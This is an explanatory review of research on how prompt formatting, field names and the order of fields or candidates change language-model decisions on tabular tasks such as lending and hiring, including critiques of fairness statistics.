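| Field order | 3.5% | 0.1% | 11.7% | 0.1% |
| Digits | 1.6% | 5.7% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| JSON | 5.7% | 7.9% | 5.8% | 23.8% |
| Example order | 34.0% | 25.9% | 9.8% | 5.1% |

The largest effect came with inputs from a skewed distribution, where renaming the fields changed the average error by 82% with ten examples. This was almost certainly an increase, which would take the error from 0.87 to 1.59, about the same as guessing the average every time.

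For comparison, the researchers ran a random forest, a conventional method that combines many decision trees. Its average error changed by at most 0.15% when they altered the field order, digits or example order. Retraining it with a different random seed changed the error by 0.14%. Like logistic regression, a random forest doesn't use field names or JSON formatting.

Liu and colleagues also ran GPT-4o-mini a second time on identical input to measure random variation. In all but two settings, individual predictions moved clearly more after a format change than between identical runs. This was true even where the average error hardly changed, such as when shuffling the fields with 20 examples moved it by less than 0.1%.

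The results also depended on the model. Llama-3-8B gave identical predictions when rerun, and none of the five changes moved its average error by more than 10% in the settings tested. Renaming the fields, which had the largest effect on GPT-4o-mini, moved Llama's error by less than 3%. TabPFN, a model built for tables, doesn't take field names. The changes that could apply to it, including column order, moved its error by 0.2% to 3% on average.

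The researchers then tried to fix the effect of example order by telling GPT-4o-mini that the examples were in no particular order. With skewed inputs, the change in error fell from 69% to 44% with ten examples and from 32% to 15% with 20, but rose from 2% to 6% with 500. Liu and colleagues call the instruction clearly ineffective, which seems a little too strong for the smaller prompts, though it did not solve the problem. They didn't report a run with the instruction and the original order, so part of these differences may come from the added sentence.

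Both language models are small and date from 2024, and the researchers tested each on one generated dataset per input distribution. The task was to predict a number, so the percentages don't show how often a loan or hiring decision would change. The results do rule out one common explanation, that a format change affects the answer only by making the facts harder to understand, because the facts here were ten numbers and the two sets of field names were about equally uninformative.

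### Does uneven attention explain it?

Because Llama-3-8B's parameters are public, Liu and colleagues could add up the attention from the predicted number to each part of the prompt. The first and last examples received more attention than those in the middle, and the same was true of the first and last fields within each example. When the researchers shuffled the fields, the extra attention went to whichever fields were now first and last.

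They call this a plausible explanation for the sensitivity. It fits the theory of position bias, but that doesn't prove it is the cause. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews older experiments in which very different attention weights produced the same prediction, and removing tokens with high attention often had little effect. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, directly raised the attention on articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16% to 24%. Two of the four models they tested, GPT-2 and a small Llama, performed no differently. These models are tiny by current standards, and the fields of a record may behave differently from function words. Still, showing that attention causes a decision to change requires altering the attention and checking the decision.

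Uneven attention also can't easily account for the 82% figure, since renaming the fields leaves each one where it was.

### Field names as information

Real field names usually give a model information that a name like "X0" doesn't. In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters, using five recent models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and 20 real datasets from science and engineering. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.

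Names helped most when the model had little else to go on. With five solved examples, adding the correct names raised the median R² by 0.34. With 100 examples, the gain was only 0.04. The researchers also altered the names or the values to see what produced the gain:

| Prompt with five examples | Gain in median R² over no names |
|---|---|
| Correct names | 0.34 |
| Correct names, but values on a different scale | 0.23 |
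| Relevant names attached to the wrong fields | 0.05 |
| Names from an unrelated subject | −0.06 |

A relevant-sounding field name is therefore of little use if it describes the wrong value. This agrees with what Hegselmann and colleagues found when they mislabelled fields.

In another experiment, Ma and colleagues had models predict how far a beam bends, which depends much more on its depth than its width. Depth and width were equal in every example the models saw, so the models couldn't learn from the numbers which one mattered more. Their predictions mostly matched what the names implied, and when the researchers swapped the two names, the predicted roles of the inputs tended to swap as well.

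The researchers then replaced the examples with ones that contradicted the names. On their scale, +1 means predictions follow the names and −1 means they follow the contradicting examples. With five contradicting examples, the median score was −0.86 for neutral labels and −0.24 for meaningful names. The researchers compare this to Bayesian updating, in which a prior belief gives way gradually as evidence accumulates. The weight of the prior ranged from 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash, so a misleading field name could matter much more in one model than in another.

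So renaming a field is not always neutral. Changing "dur" to "duration" may give the model information it lacked, in which case a different answer could be a better one. The effect should be strongest in zero-shot prompts, which have no solved cases to correct the model's interpretation of the name. Ma and colleagues did not test lending or hiring, so their results don't show how a name like "foreign worker" affects a loan decision, but the model's learned associations with those words could affect the answer in the same way.

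### Familiar layouts

In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (2022), Gonen, Iyer and colleagues proposed that prompts work better when they resemble the text a model was trained on. They measured this resemblance with perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a low probability to a text. Across many tasks, prompts with lower perplexity performed better.

Research on data formats suggests the same explanation. *Lost in Serialization* (2025) gave models problems about networks of points and links, written in several notations. A small model fine-tuned on one notation did best with that notation on 28 of 49 tasks. A Qwen model without this training did best with JSON, which is common on the internet. The largest model, gpt-oss-120B, was about equally accurate with all but one of the notations.

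*Latent Bridges for Multi-Table Question Answering* (2026) separates the effect of a format itself from the effect of a mismatch with the training format. Its system answers questions about tables. Accuracy dropped when the researchers switched to a new table format only at test time, but most of the loss disappeared when they also trained the system on that format. A lender that fine-tunes a model on one template and later changes its software could run into the same mismatch.

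General-purpose models also differ in which layout they handle best. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) compared tables in HTML, the language of web pages, with tables in Markdown, a simpler text notation. The GPT models did at least as well with HTML, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did substantially better with Markdown. Differences in training data are a likely reason, but comparing finished models can't confirm it.

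*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence of what goes wrong inside a model when a prompt fails. It studied simple tasks, such as finding antonyms, where different prompts could change accuracy by a factor of four. Some attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, produced output that corresponds to a description of the task, such as "opposite". On average, 73% of these heads were the same whether the prompt gave an instruction or examples, but successful prompts activated them more strongly. When a prompt failed, another association could determine the answer. For instance, when the task was to name the maker of the Bluesmobile, a car from a film, the model sometimes named the film.

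Yang and colleagues then replaced the activity of these heads in failed prompts with the average from successful ones and amplified it. This fixed some of the failures, which is better evidence of a cause than an attention pattern alone. Nobody knows yet whether the same explanation holds for a judgment as complex as a credit decision.

### A mathematical account

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat the model as a mathematical function. At any layer, the model represents a prompt as a vector h, and the log probability of a given answer word is some function f(h). Two prompts with the same meaning have vectors h₀ and h₁. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by its slope at one point, which gives

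f(h₁) − f(h₀) ≈ ∇f(h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

where ∇f(h₀) is the slope in every direction. The size of the difference is then at most about

‖∇f(h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

or steepness times distance. If a model gave every layout of a record nearly the same vector, the distance would be close to zero and the layout would hardly matter.

The opposite happened in the small models that Liu and Chu tested. In one three-billion-parameter Llama model, the distance between the vectors for prompts with the same meaning grew from almost 0 to about 70 over the layers. When the researchers forced this distance to zero at a chosen layer, the model became less sensitive. Typing errors moved the vectors further than stray spaces and capitals did, and paraphrases moved them least.

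The formula gives only an upper limit, and the real difference can be far below it. The approximation is also less reliable over long distances, so it is weakest in the later layers. Liu and Chu contrast their result with an image classifier that moves similar pictures closer together for much of its depth. However, they scaled the classifier's vectors to length one, so no distance could exceed 2. The language model's growth to 70 may partly come from its vectors getting longer.

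They also found that the template usually explained more of the variation in the answer word's score than the question did. But a template that raises the scores of "Y" and "N" by the same amount doesn't change the decision about an applicant.

### Which models are less sensitive?

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 50 open models using templates that differed in small details such as capital letters and separators. They split each answer's score into contributions from combinations of words, which they call interactions. For example, "green" and "hand" have a joint effect when they form an idiom for a beginner. They then measured how much these contributions changed between templates.

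Four things went with lower sensitivity:

- more parameters, within the same family of models
- fine-tuning on instructions or conversations
- solved examples in the prompt, with most of the benefit usually coming from the first one
- a dense design, in which every parameter takes part in every computation (mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, were more sensitive)

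None of these removed the problem. Qin and colleagues' measure can range from 0 to 2, and even the most stable model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 1.27. In the cases they examined where the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the important interactions still changed substantially. The scores therefore don't measure how often decisions flip, and a change inside the model doesn't harm a person whose decision stays the same. However, models with lower scores tended to give more consistent answers.

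*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) is more pessimistic about fine-tuning on instructions, concluding from a review of earlier research that it raises average performance but leaves sensitivity to prompts largely intact. Both findings may be right, since Qin and colleagues measured changes inside the model and much of the earlier research measured accuracy. A remedy can also work for one kind of format change and fail for another. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with normally distributed inputs, going from 10 to 500 examples reduced the effect of example order from 34% to 10% but left the effect of field names almost unchanged. Fine-tuning cut the effect of field names to 2%, but the effect of switching to JSON rose from about 6% to 24%.

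## How much does the serialization template change loan and risk decisions?

The loan study by Azime and colleagues is the most direct test so far. Besides JSON, GReaT and LIFT, they tried a list, short sentences, HTML and LaTeX (a typesetting language). Eight of the ten models were versions of Meta's LLaMA-3 or Google's Gemma-2, and the other two were FinMA models, which had extra training on financial tasks. They set aside a fifth of each dataset for testing and averaged the results over the three wordings of the question.

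They measured performance with the weighted F1 score. For one class, such as good borrowers,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of good borrowers the model approved, FP the number of bad borrowers it approved, and FN the number of good borrowers it refused. The weighted score averages the F1 of both classes according to their share of the applicants. In the German data, 70% of applicants are good credit risks. A rule that approves everyone scores 0.82 for the good class and 0 for the bad class, or 0.58 overall.

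With JSON and no solved examples, no model did as well as logistic regression on any of the three countries' data. On the German data, no model beat the better of two rules that ignore the applicant, approving everyone or refusing everyone. One model beat the better rule on the Ghanaian data and seven did on the American data, mostly by small margins.

No template was best for every model and dataset, and text that read more naturally didn't reliably help. The best results on the Ghanaian data came from GReaT with one Gemma model and LIFT with one LLaMA model. On the German data, the FinMA models did best with the list and the short sentences. On the American data, Gemma-2-27b-it was the best model with every template except LIFT. A few of these combinations slightly outperformed logistic regression, although Azime and colleagues write in their conclusion that every model did worse when it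 had no examples.

The choice of template mattered less when the prompt included solved examples. These examples raised F1 by 4.9% to 59.6%, with most of the gain coming from the first two, and the remaining differences between templates were modest.

### Do some templates widen the gap between women and men?

Azime and colleagues conclude that GReaT and LIFT can raise F1 but also increase unfairness. Their evidence that unfairness increases is weak.

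The first problem is that, with JSON and no examples, both the statistical parity gap and the equal opportunity gap started at 0.00 in nine of the 30 combinations of model and country, probably because many models gave every applicant the same answer. If a new template gets such a model to distinguish between applicants, F1 will probably rise and some gap will almost certainly appear. In an invented example, 140 of 200 applicants (62 women and 138 men) would repay. Under the second template, the model refuses 40 people, 25 of whom would have defaulted.

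| | Template 1: approves everyone | Template 2: refuses 40 people |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted F1 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Women approved | 62 of 62 | 46 of 62 (74%) |
| Men approved | 138 of 138 | 114 of 138 (83%) |
| Statistical parity gap | 0.00 | 0.08 |

The second template is more accurate but has a wider statistical parity gap. Even a perfect predictor would show such a gap if men and women repaid at different rates.

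The test sets are also small. The German one has 200 people, about 62 of them women. If a model approves a share p of each group, the standard error of the difference in approval rates is

√[ p(1 − p)/62 + p(1 − p)/138 ]

The standard error of the gap is 0.076 when p is 0.5 and 0.061 when p is 0.8. By the usual statistical standard, a gap must be about twice that size, or 0.12 to 0.15, before chance is an unlikely explanation. The largest statistical parity gap for any model with JSON was 0.13, for FinMA-7B-full on the German data. That is borderline, and chance alone should produce one or two such results among 30 combinations. Averaging over three prompts doesn't remove this uncertainty, because all three runs used the same people.

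The equal opportunity gap is even less precise because it uses only applicants who actually qualified. In the German data, that is about 140 people, perhaps 43 women and 97 men, which gives a standard error of up to 0.09. FinMA-7B-full's gap of 0.16 is also borderline on this measure.

The strangest figure belongs to a baseline that approved people at random. Its equal opportunity gap on the German data was 0.38, more than twice that of any language model in the table. Chance alone would produce a gap of that size less than once in 10,000 tries. It also fits poorly with the same baseline's statistical parity gap of 0.15. If men and women are equally likely to qualify, then

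0.15 = 0.7 × 0.38 + 0.3 × g

where g is the gap among applicants who did not qualify. This gives g = −0.39. The random rule would have had to strongly favour men among good borrowers and women among bad ones. A mistake in the calculation or the table is more likely, and if the same code produced the other equal opportunity figures, they may be wrong too. The random baseline's gap on the American data was 0.35, which is easier to get by chance if that test set is small. Azime and colleagues mention that the random baseline is an exception among the baselines but don't explain why.

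### Comparing templates on the same people

An auditor can measure the template's effect on the gender gap much more precisely with the same 200 applicants by comparing each person's decisions under both templates. If the test set happens to contain unusually weak female applicants, the gap will look too wide under both templates, and most of that error cancels when the auditor subtracts one gap from the other.

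For each applicant, let d be 1 if the new template turns a refusal into an approval, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 if nothing changes. The change in the statistical parity gap is the average d among men minus the average d among women. If a share f of decisions flip in each group, about equally in both directions, the standard error of this change is

√( f/62 + f/138 )

| Flip rate | Standard error of the change in the gap |
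|---|---|
| 5% | 0.034 |
| 15% | 0.059 |
| 50% | 0.108 |

The last row also applies if an auditor tests each template on a different set of 200 people, with half of them approved. Pairing helps most when the templates mostly agree. Even with pairing and a flip rate of 15%, the gap would have to change by about 0.12 to be distinguishable from chance in a test of this size. Detecting a change of 0.05 would take at least 1,100 people.

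*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* shows the benefit of pairing in a related test. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically white or typically Black. The approval rates were 27.27% and 27.13%. In 22 pairs the two decisions differed, 12 in favour of the white name and 10 in favour of the Black name, which is well within chance. The standard error was about 0.3 percentage points. With two separate samples of 1,500 people it would have been about 1.6 points. (The version of the model without instruction training approved every application, so its gap was zero as well.)

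Azime and colleagues tested every template on the same applicants, so they could have made a paired comparison, but they reported the gaps for each template separately.

### What changed along with the layout

LIFT and some other templates correct the field names, which matters most for the Ghanaian data, where the original names include "xperience", "educatn" and "relatnshp". GReaT and LIFT also did best on this data, so the corrected spelling could explain some of the improvement.

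Another field in the Ghanaian data, "ration", is the amount granted divided by the amount requested. A refused applicant would have a ratio of zero, so the field nearly reveals whether the lender granted the loan, which is the outcome to be predicted. If the researchers left it in, logistic regression could learn this relationship from past cases, while a language model would have to infer it from a misleading name. The comparison would then be weak evidence about credit judgment in Ghana.

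The dataset descriptions are also inconsistent. In the summary table, the Ghanaian data have 614 applicants and 13 fields, and the American data have 1,451 applicants and 18 fields. But the lists in the appendix contain 17 items for Ghana and 13 for the United States, counting the outcome. The table's two rows were probably swapped. If so, the American test set has about 123 people instead of 290, which makes the standard errors for its gaps about 50% larger. The largest equal opportunity gap of any language model with JSON, 0.17 for Gemma-2-27b-it, comes from the American data.

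The researchers also used log-likelihood scoring, which can exaggerate the effect of a template. Newer research suggests that the scoring method mainly affects small models, at least in how they rank people. In *Do You Even Need More Data?*, Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026) compared scoring with written answers on 32 real datasets. They measured AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. Without examples, Qwen3-14B had an average AUC of 0.71 with written answers and 0.70 with scoring. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B had 0.62 with written answers and 0.53 with scoring.

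AUC doesn't depend on the cutoff, though, and the cutoff determines who gets a loan. In the census income test by Cruz and colleagues, one Gemma model had an AUC of 0.84, so it ranked people well, but its accuracy was only 37% because nearly everyone's score fell on the same side of 0.5. If a template shifted every score slightly, a model like this could go from approving almost everyone to refusing many people, even if the ranking barely changed. This may explain some of the large differences in F1 between templates in the loan study. To check, the researchers would have to compare the scores directly or choose a separate cutoff for each template.

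### Templates in 2022

The earliest broad comparison of templates is the one by Hegselmann and colleagues in *TabLLM*. They fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter model called T0 on up to several hundred records from each of nine public datasets. Some of their templates were plausible choices for a real system, and others deliberately removed or scrambled information:

- a list of values without field names
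- a list in which every value had the name of another field
- a list in which the values themselves were consistently swapped, so that one education level, for example, always appeared as another

All three did poorly with little or no training, and swapping the values hurt performance the most. The wrong field names made a difference only up to about 16 training records. With 256 records, every template performed nearly as well as the best one, because the model had learned what each position in the list meant regardless of its label.

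German credit was one of the model's weakest datasets. Without training, its AUC was 0.53, close to guessing, compared with 0.84 for census incomes. Training on four records raised the German credit AUC to 0.69. Comparing templates on this dataset without examples, as the loan study did, therefore mostly means comparing predictions that are close to chance. Hegselmann and colleagues didn't report gaps between groups.

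### Templates in current models

Newer models are still sensitive to the template. Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026), in *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, tested seven models on 3,481 records from ten datasets used in *TabLLM* and a later study. Three were ordinary language models, and four were "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The standard prompt described the fields and then gave the record as an array, a row of bare values in brackets. The researchers replaced the array with other templates and counted how many decisions changed. They also sent the identical prompt twice to measure how often decisions changed when the prompt did not.

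| Model | Noise floor | Flip rate with sentences | Flip rate with JSON | F1 with array | F1 with JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 4.7% | 14.1% | 14.7% | 52.1 | 56.4 |
| Clef | 1.6% | 14.3% | 13.7% | 58.4 | 59.3 |
| Kev-27B | 0.6% | 14.4% | 17.0% | 55.2 | 56.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 0.0% | 17.9% | 17.6% | 61.2 | 64.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13.3% | 17.5% | 17.6% | 62.5 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.1% | 18.4% | 17.4% | 52.2 | 59.6 |
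| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.4% | 19.0% | 17.5% | 44.0 | 47.7 |

The first four are the decision models. F1 ranges from 0 to 100 and weights each class equally. With lists and Markdown tables included, the flip rates ranged from 12% to 21%.

For most of the models, noise explains only a small part of these changes. GPT-6 Luna is the exception, because the researchers ran it with random word choice. OpenAI also offers it as a decision model, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, which always gave the same answer to the same prompt. Switching to JSON changed 17.6% of decisions in both versions. The template caused all of the changes in the decision model, but many of those in the ordinary version would have happened without it.

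The figures probably overstate how many decisions would change if a bank moved from JSON to sentences. Zhang and colleagues measured every flip against the array, which separates the values from their descriptions and was the weakest format for six of the seven models. For each model, the F1 scores of the list, sentences and JSON were within about two points of one another. Switching between these three formats may still change decisions about individual people, but the researchers didn't report those flip rates. In a separate task, finding unusual records, switching from the array to a list, sentences or JSON changed only 3% to 6% of decisions for four of the models. The researchers also ran GPT-6 Luna with its reasoning switched off, which may have made it less consistent.

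Zhang and colleagues repeated two of the tests from *TabLLM*. GPT-6 Luna's F1 fell from 62.5 to 49.4 without field names and to 46.2 with the names attached to the wrong values. A flip rate is hard to interpret alone because it doesn't show whether the changed decisions raised or lowered F1. For Qwen3.8-27B, attaching names to the wrong values changed 12.2% of decisions and lowered F1 by 8 points, while using JSON changed 17.4% and raised F1 by 7 points.

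Solved examples improved accuracy but didn't make individual decisions stable. When the researchers reordered the same 16 examples or wrote them as text instead of arrays, most models changed 7% to 15% of their decisions, while F1 moved by at most 3 points. Hegselmann and colleagues had found that performance differences between templates shrink as training data increase, but they measured average performance and trained the model on the examples.

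Most of the decisions that changed were ones in which the models had low confidence. Zhang and colleagues sorted the decision models' answers by confidence and counted how many changed under at least one of six rewrites (the four templates and two changes of column order). In the least confident quarter, 77% to 81% of decisions changed, compared with 1% to 3% in the most confident quarter. A lender could use this to send uncertain cases to a person, but that would not catch every error. Jev was wrong in all versions of the prompt for 23% of records, and its average confidence in those answers was about the same as in its consistently correct ones.

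With about 64 or more labelled records, conventional methods matched or beat every language model in the study. A bank that already has thousands of past loans could avoid most of the template problem by using a conventional method.

### Gaps between groups on other data

Early research on gaps between groups mostly used a single template. Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, gave GPT-3.5 records from three standard datasets, with one field per line. The datasets were German Credit; Adult, which comes from the 1994 US census and is used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000; and COMPAS, which is used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years.

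The equal opportunity gap between men and women on Adult was 0.48, and the statistical parity gap between African-American defendants and others on COMPAS was 0.42. Conventional models had much smaller gaps on both datasets. On German credit, GPT-3.5 rated almost everyone a good risk, so the gaps were close to zero and its accuracy was close to 50%. The same pattern appeared in the loan study two years later.

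When Liu and colleagues also removed the field for sex or race, the Adult gap fell from 0.48 to 0.27 and the COMPAS gap from 0.42 to 0.24. Removing a field changes the facts rather than their format, but both drops are larger than any gap that Azime and colleagues measured for a language model with JSON. Including such a field may therefore matter more than the choice of template.

In Cruz and colleagues' census test, two models gave Black people scores averaging 0.13 and 0.17 lower than those of Asian people with the same actual chance of a high income. Most of the other models showed no difference that large, and in some the bias went the other way. Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, also used one way of writing the record, and changed the instructions and examples to bring approval rates for men and women closer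 together.

Some 2026 studies measure gaps between groups but not how the template changes decisions. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compares language models with conventional methods. On one credit dataset, a conventional model was 81% accurate with a gap of 0.021 between the sexes, while one of the language-model methods was 63% accurate with a gap of 0.025. *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (2026) varied the number of fields given to the model. Adding up to ten fields to the most important one didn't reliably narrow the gaps and sometimes widened them.

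*Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) comes closest to a new test of format and fairness. It gave automated credit workflows the same information in different file types. In one dataset, three workflows treated combinations of age and job very differently when the file was a CSV (a plain-text table with commas between the values), but the decision rates for these groups were identical with the other file types. A workflow from Google also reversed its decision about a 50-year-old married man with one late payment in six months when only the format changed.

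The disparity score for the CSV files reached 2.00, which can't be a simple difference in approval rates, since that never exceeds 1. The score is also the highest of many results across workflows, file types and pairs of attributes, so it is probably inflated by chance. Even so, the study is evidence that changing the format can create a gap between groups in a recent system.

Nobody appears to have repeated Azime and colleagues' comparison of templates with current models and a large enough sample. The 160,000 census records on which Cruz and colleagues tested their models would be suitable. If half of those people were women and 15% of decisions flipped between two templates, the standard error of the change in the gap would be about 0.002, compared with 0.059 for the German test set.

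## Does the order of fields or of candidates change the outcome?

Anyone who writes a prompt comparing several people has to choose an order for the people and for the fields in each record. A position effect is a change in the outcome caused only by where a person or field appears in the text. The evidence for position effects is stronger for lists of people than for the fields of a single record.

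### Fields within one record

Gardner, Perdomo and Schmidt (2024) ran an early test of field order in *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling*. They fine-tuned a Llama model on a large collection of internet tables to make TabuLa-8B, then randomly shuffled the columns in 32 prediction tasks. Accuracy fell slightly, but the confidence intervals for the original and shuffled versions overlapped whether the prompt had 0, 8, 16 or 32 solved examples.

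Their explanation is that people who compile datasets arrange the columns sensibly, for instance by putting the date first or a stock's high and low prices side by side, and that shuffling separates related fields. If so, keeping a loan's amount next to its duration might help a model slightly.

However, overlapping intervals are a lenient test. The researchers used at most 128 records per task, or 4,096 in all. At 60% accuracy, each interval would extend at least 1.5 points on either side of the average, so two intervals could overlap even if the accuracies differed by almost 3 points.

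*Enhancing Tabular Learners with Context-Aware Semantic Embeddings* (Schindler, Schambach and Höhne, 2026) tested five random column orders and found no statistically significant difference between them. Average classification accuracy ranged from 80.7% to 81.3% on one group of datasets and from 85.8% to 86.2% on another. The language model in this study only turns each row into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes the row's meaning. A separate model for tables makes the prediction from the embedding and the original fields.

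That significance test would usually find no difference even if every shuffle changed many predictions. It compared how the five orders ranked across many datasets, but each order was random, so "order 1" was an unrelated arrangement in every dataset and there was no reason for it to do consistently better than "order 2". The narrow range of the averages is better evidence that order matters little for overall performance.

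Neither of these tests measured how many individual predictions changed. Liu, Yang and Adomavicius found, using made-up numbers, that shuffling the fields can change individual predictions even when the average error hardly changes. The same could be true of TabuLa-8B.

*On Psychology of AI* (2025) adapted a 1946 psychology experiment, giving models two candidates with the same good and bad traits listed in different orders. When asked to choose between them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every time because the candidates were the same. When models rated the candidates and the ratings differed, the candidate whose bad traits came first tended to get the higher rating. These models are old, and a list of adjectives is much simpler than a credit file, but a credit file also presents good and bad facts in an order that somebody chose.

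### Random shuffles and worst cases

*The Power of Order* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects when models answered questions about whole tables, such as which sports competition had the highest average attendance. The tables were small, with about ten rows and five columns. The researchers shuffled the rows and columns but kept the headings at the top, and used Gemini 2.5 to score each answer from 0 to 1 against the correct one. WTQ, TATQA and FeTaQA are three sets of such questions.

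| Model and question set | Original order | One random shuffle | Worst of 20 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, WTQ | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, TATQA | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o, FeTaQA | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5, WTQ | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5, TATQA | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5, FeTaQA | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

A single random shuffle shows the effect of an arbitrary order. The last column uses the most damaging of 20 shuffles for each question, so its values would be lower even if order had no effect and results only varied randomly between runs.

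With open models, whose internal calculations are visible, the researchers could search more efficiently for orders that lower the score. A table with ten rows and five columns has about 435 million possible arrangements, too many to try one by one. Their method starts from a blend of row orders, represented by a grid of numbers showing how much of each row is in each position. It repeatedly adjusts the grid to make the correct answer less probable, with a penalty for staying blended, and then picks the real order closest to the result. A second grid does the same for columns. On WTQ, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score fell from 0.46 to 0.31 with a random shuffle and to 0.22 with this search.

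A lender has no reason to look for the most damaging order, so the random shuffles better reflect ordinary use. But even a record with six fields has 720 possible orders, and someone who wanted a particular answer about an applicant could try 20 of them and keep the one that produced it.

The failures were concentrated in certain questions. GPT-4o scored 0.65 on WTQ when each question was graded on its worst result from 20 shuffles. If scores are read as shares of correct answers, about a third of the questions failed at least once. Almost all would have done so if every shuffle had an independent 22% chance of making the answer wrong. The questions that did fail must have failed in more than half of their shuffles, although GPT-4o had answered nearly all of them correctly in the original order.

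One possible reason is that some shuffles removed real information. Financial tables often have subtotals and subheadings that make sense only next to certain rows. Dong and colleagues removed questions that depend on order, but they searched for words such as "first" and "last", which would miss this problem. Lost information can't explain everything, though, because reversing only the columns leaves every row in place and still lowered GPT-4o's scores by 0.04 to 0.18. Reversing only the rows lowered them by 0.01 to 0.04.

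Column order is also the closer parallel to field order in a record. But the headings in these tables appear only once, at the top, so the model has to match each value to its heading. In a template such as JSON, each value has its name next to it, so shuffling may do less harm. Dong and colleagues expect the problem to extend to JSON but did not test it.

### Models built for tables

Unlike language models, models built only for tables could work without any signal of position, but several leading ones include it. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that provide this signal in TabPFN, TabICL and Mitra. These models predict outcomes for new cases from a table of past cases with known outcomes, without further training. Changing only the column order could shift accuracy on a dataset by up to 8 percentage points.

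| Model | Source of order sensitivity | Effect of removing the position signal |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | A position signal for each pair of columns | Accuracy stays the same. Swapping columns within a pair, or swapping whole pairs, no longer matters. |
| TabICLv1 | Rotary position encoding, which rotates a column's vector by an angle that depends on its place | Column order no longer matters, but accuracy falls by about 15 points. |
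| TabICLv2 | The same encoding, plus groups of columns formed in a circle | Accuracy stays almost the same. Moving columns from the end to the front no longer matters. |
| Mitra | None | There is no signal to remove. When the researchers shuffled the columns, at least 99.5% of predictions stayed the same. |

The signals have a purpose. Suppose a table has three yes/no fields, each of which is "yes" half the time, and only the first field determines the outcome. A model that can't tell the columns apart knows only how many of the three answers are "yes". When there is one "yes", it is in the first field in one record out of three, so the best guess is right for the other two. The same reasoning gives two out of three when there are two. Over the eight possible records, the model can therefore be right about at most

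1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6

or 75%. A position signal lets it tell the columns apart. Mitra manages without one, probably in part because it takes in the outcomes of past cases from its first layer and can learn how each column relates to them.

When Biloš and colleagues trained TabICLv1 from scratch without the position encoding, it reached 82.1% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the usual version. Sensitivity to column order is therefore mostly a design choice in this kind of model, and a bank that wants to rule it out can choose a model like Mitra. The bank would still have to number the outcomes, such as 0 for default and 1 for repayment, and the predictions of all these models depend somewhat on that numbering. The researchers found that running the model once for each outcome fixes this.

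### Candidates in one prompt

Roy and colleagues provide the most detailed recent test of candidate order in hiring. They used 210 résumés, with 15 versions for each of 14 jobs in India. For each job, the baseline version had all the required qualifications, seven versions lacked one to three of them, and seven had one to three extra qualifications that the employer would prefer. Human experts agreed with the intended ranking in about 80% of 186 comparisons, so the researchers had a reasonable basis for calling one résumé stronger than another.

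They asked four open models for judgments in six ways:

- a decision to shortlist or reject
- a grade from 1 to 5
- a score from 0 to 100
- a checklist of which qualifications were present, absent or unclear
- a choice of the stronger of two résumés, or a tie
- a ranking of four résumés

All four models chose the stronger of two résumés significantly more often when it came second. The difference was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the stronger résumé came first, these two models chose it less than half the time.

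Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker résumé was more likely to win when the stronger one came first, but this doesn't follow because the models could also call a tie. If a model chose the stronger résumé in 45% of cases and called a tie in 35%, the weaker one would win in only 20%. Even so, an employer using such a model would often fail to pick the better candidate just because that candidate came first.

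For groups of four, the researchers tried all 24 orders. The strongest résumé was the most likely to win overall, but its chances were highest when it was listed last and fell the closer it was to the top. This doesn't match the U-shaped pattern of influence that Chowdhury derived for transformers, which would give the first position an advantage over the middle ones. But a more influential position doesn't always help a candidate, since it can also draw attention to their weaknesses.

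Judging one résumé at a time avoids candidate order effects, but some ways of doing it work poorly. After the researchers removed three required qualifications, Nemotron-3-Ultra shortlisted the résumé less often in only 2 of the 14 jobs, compared with 12 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When using checklists, the models caught between 26% and 87% of the removed qualifications. Scoring from 0 to 100 worked best, with every model giving lower scores in at least 13 of the 14 jobs. A drop of any size counted, so chance may have contributed to some of these results.

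### Why there is no standard correction

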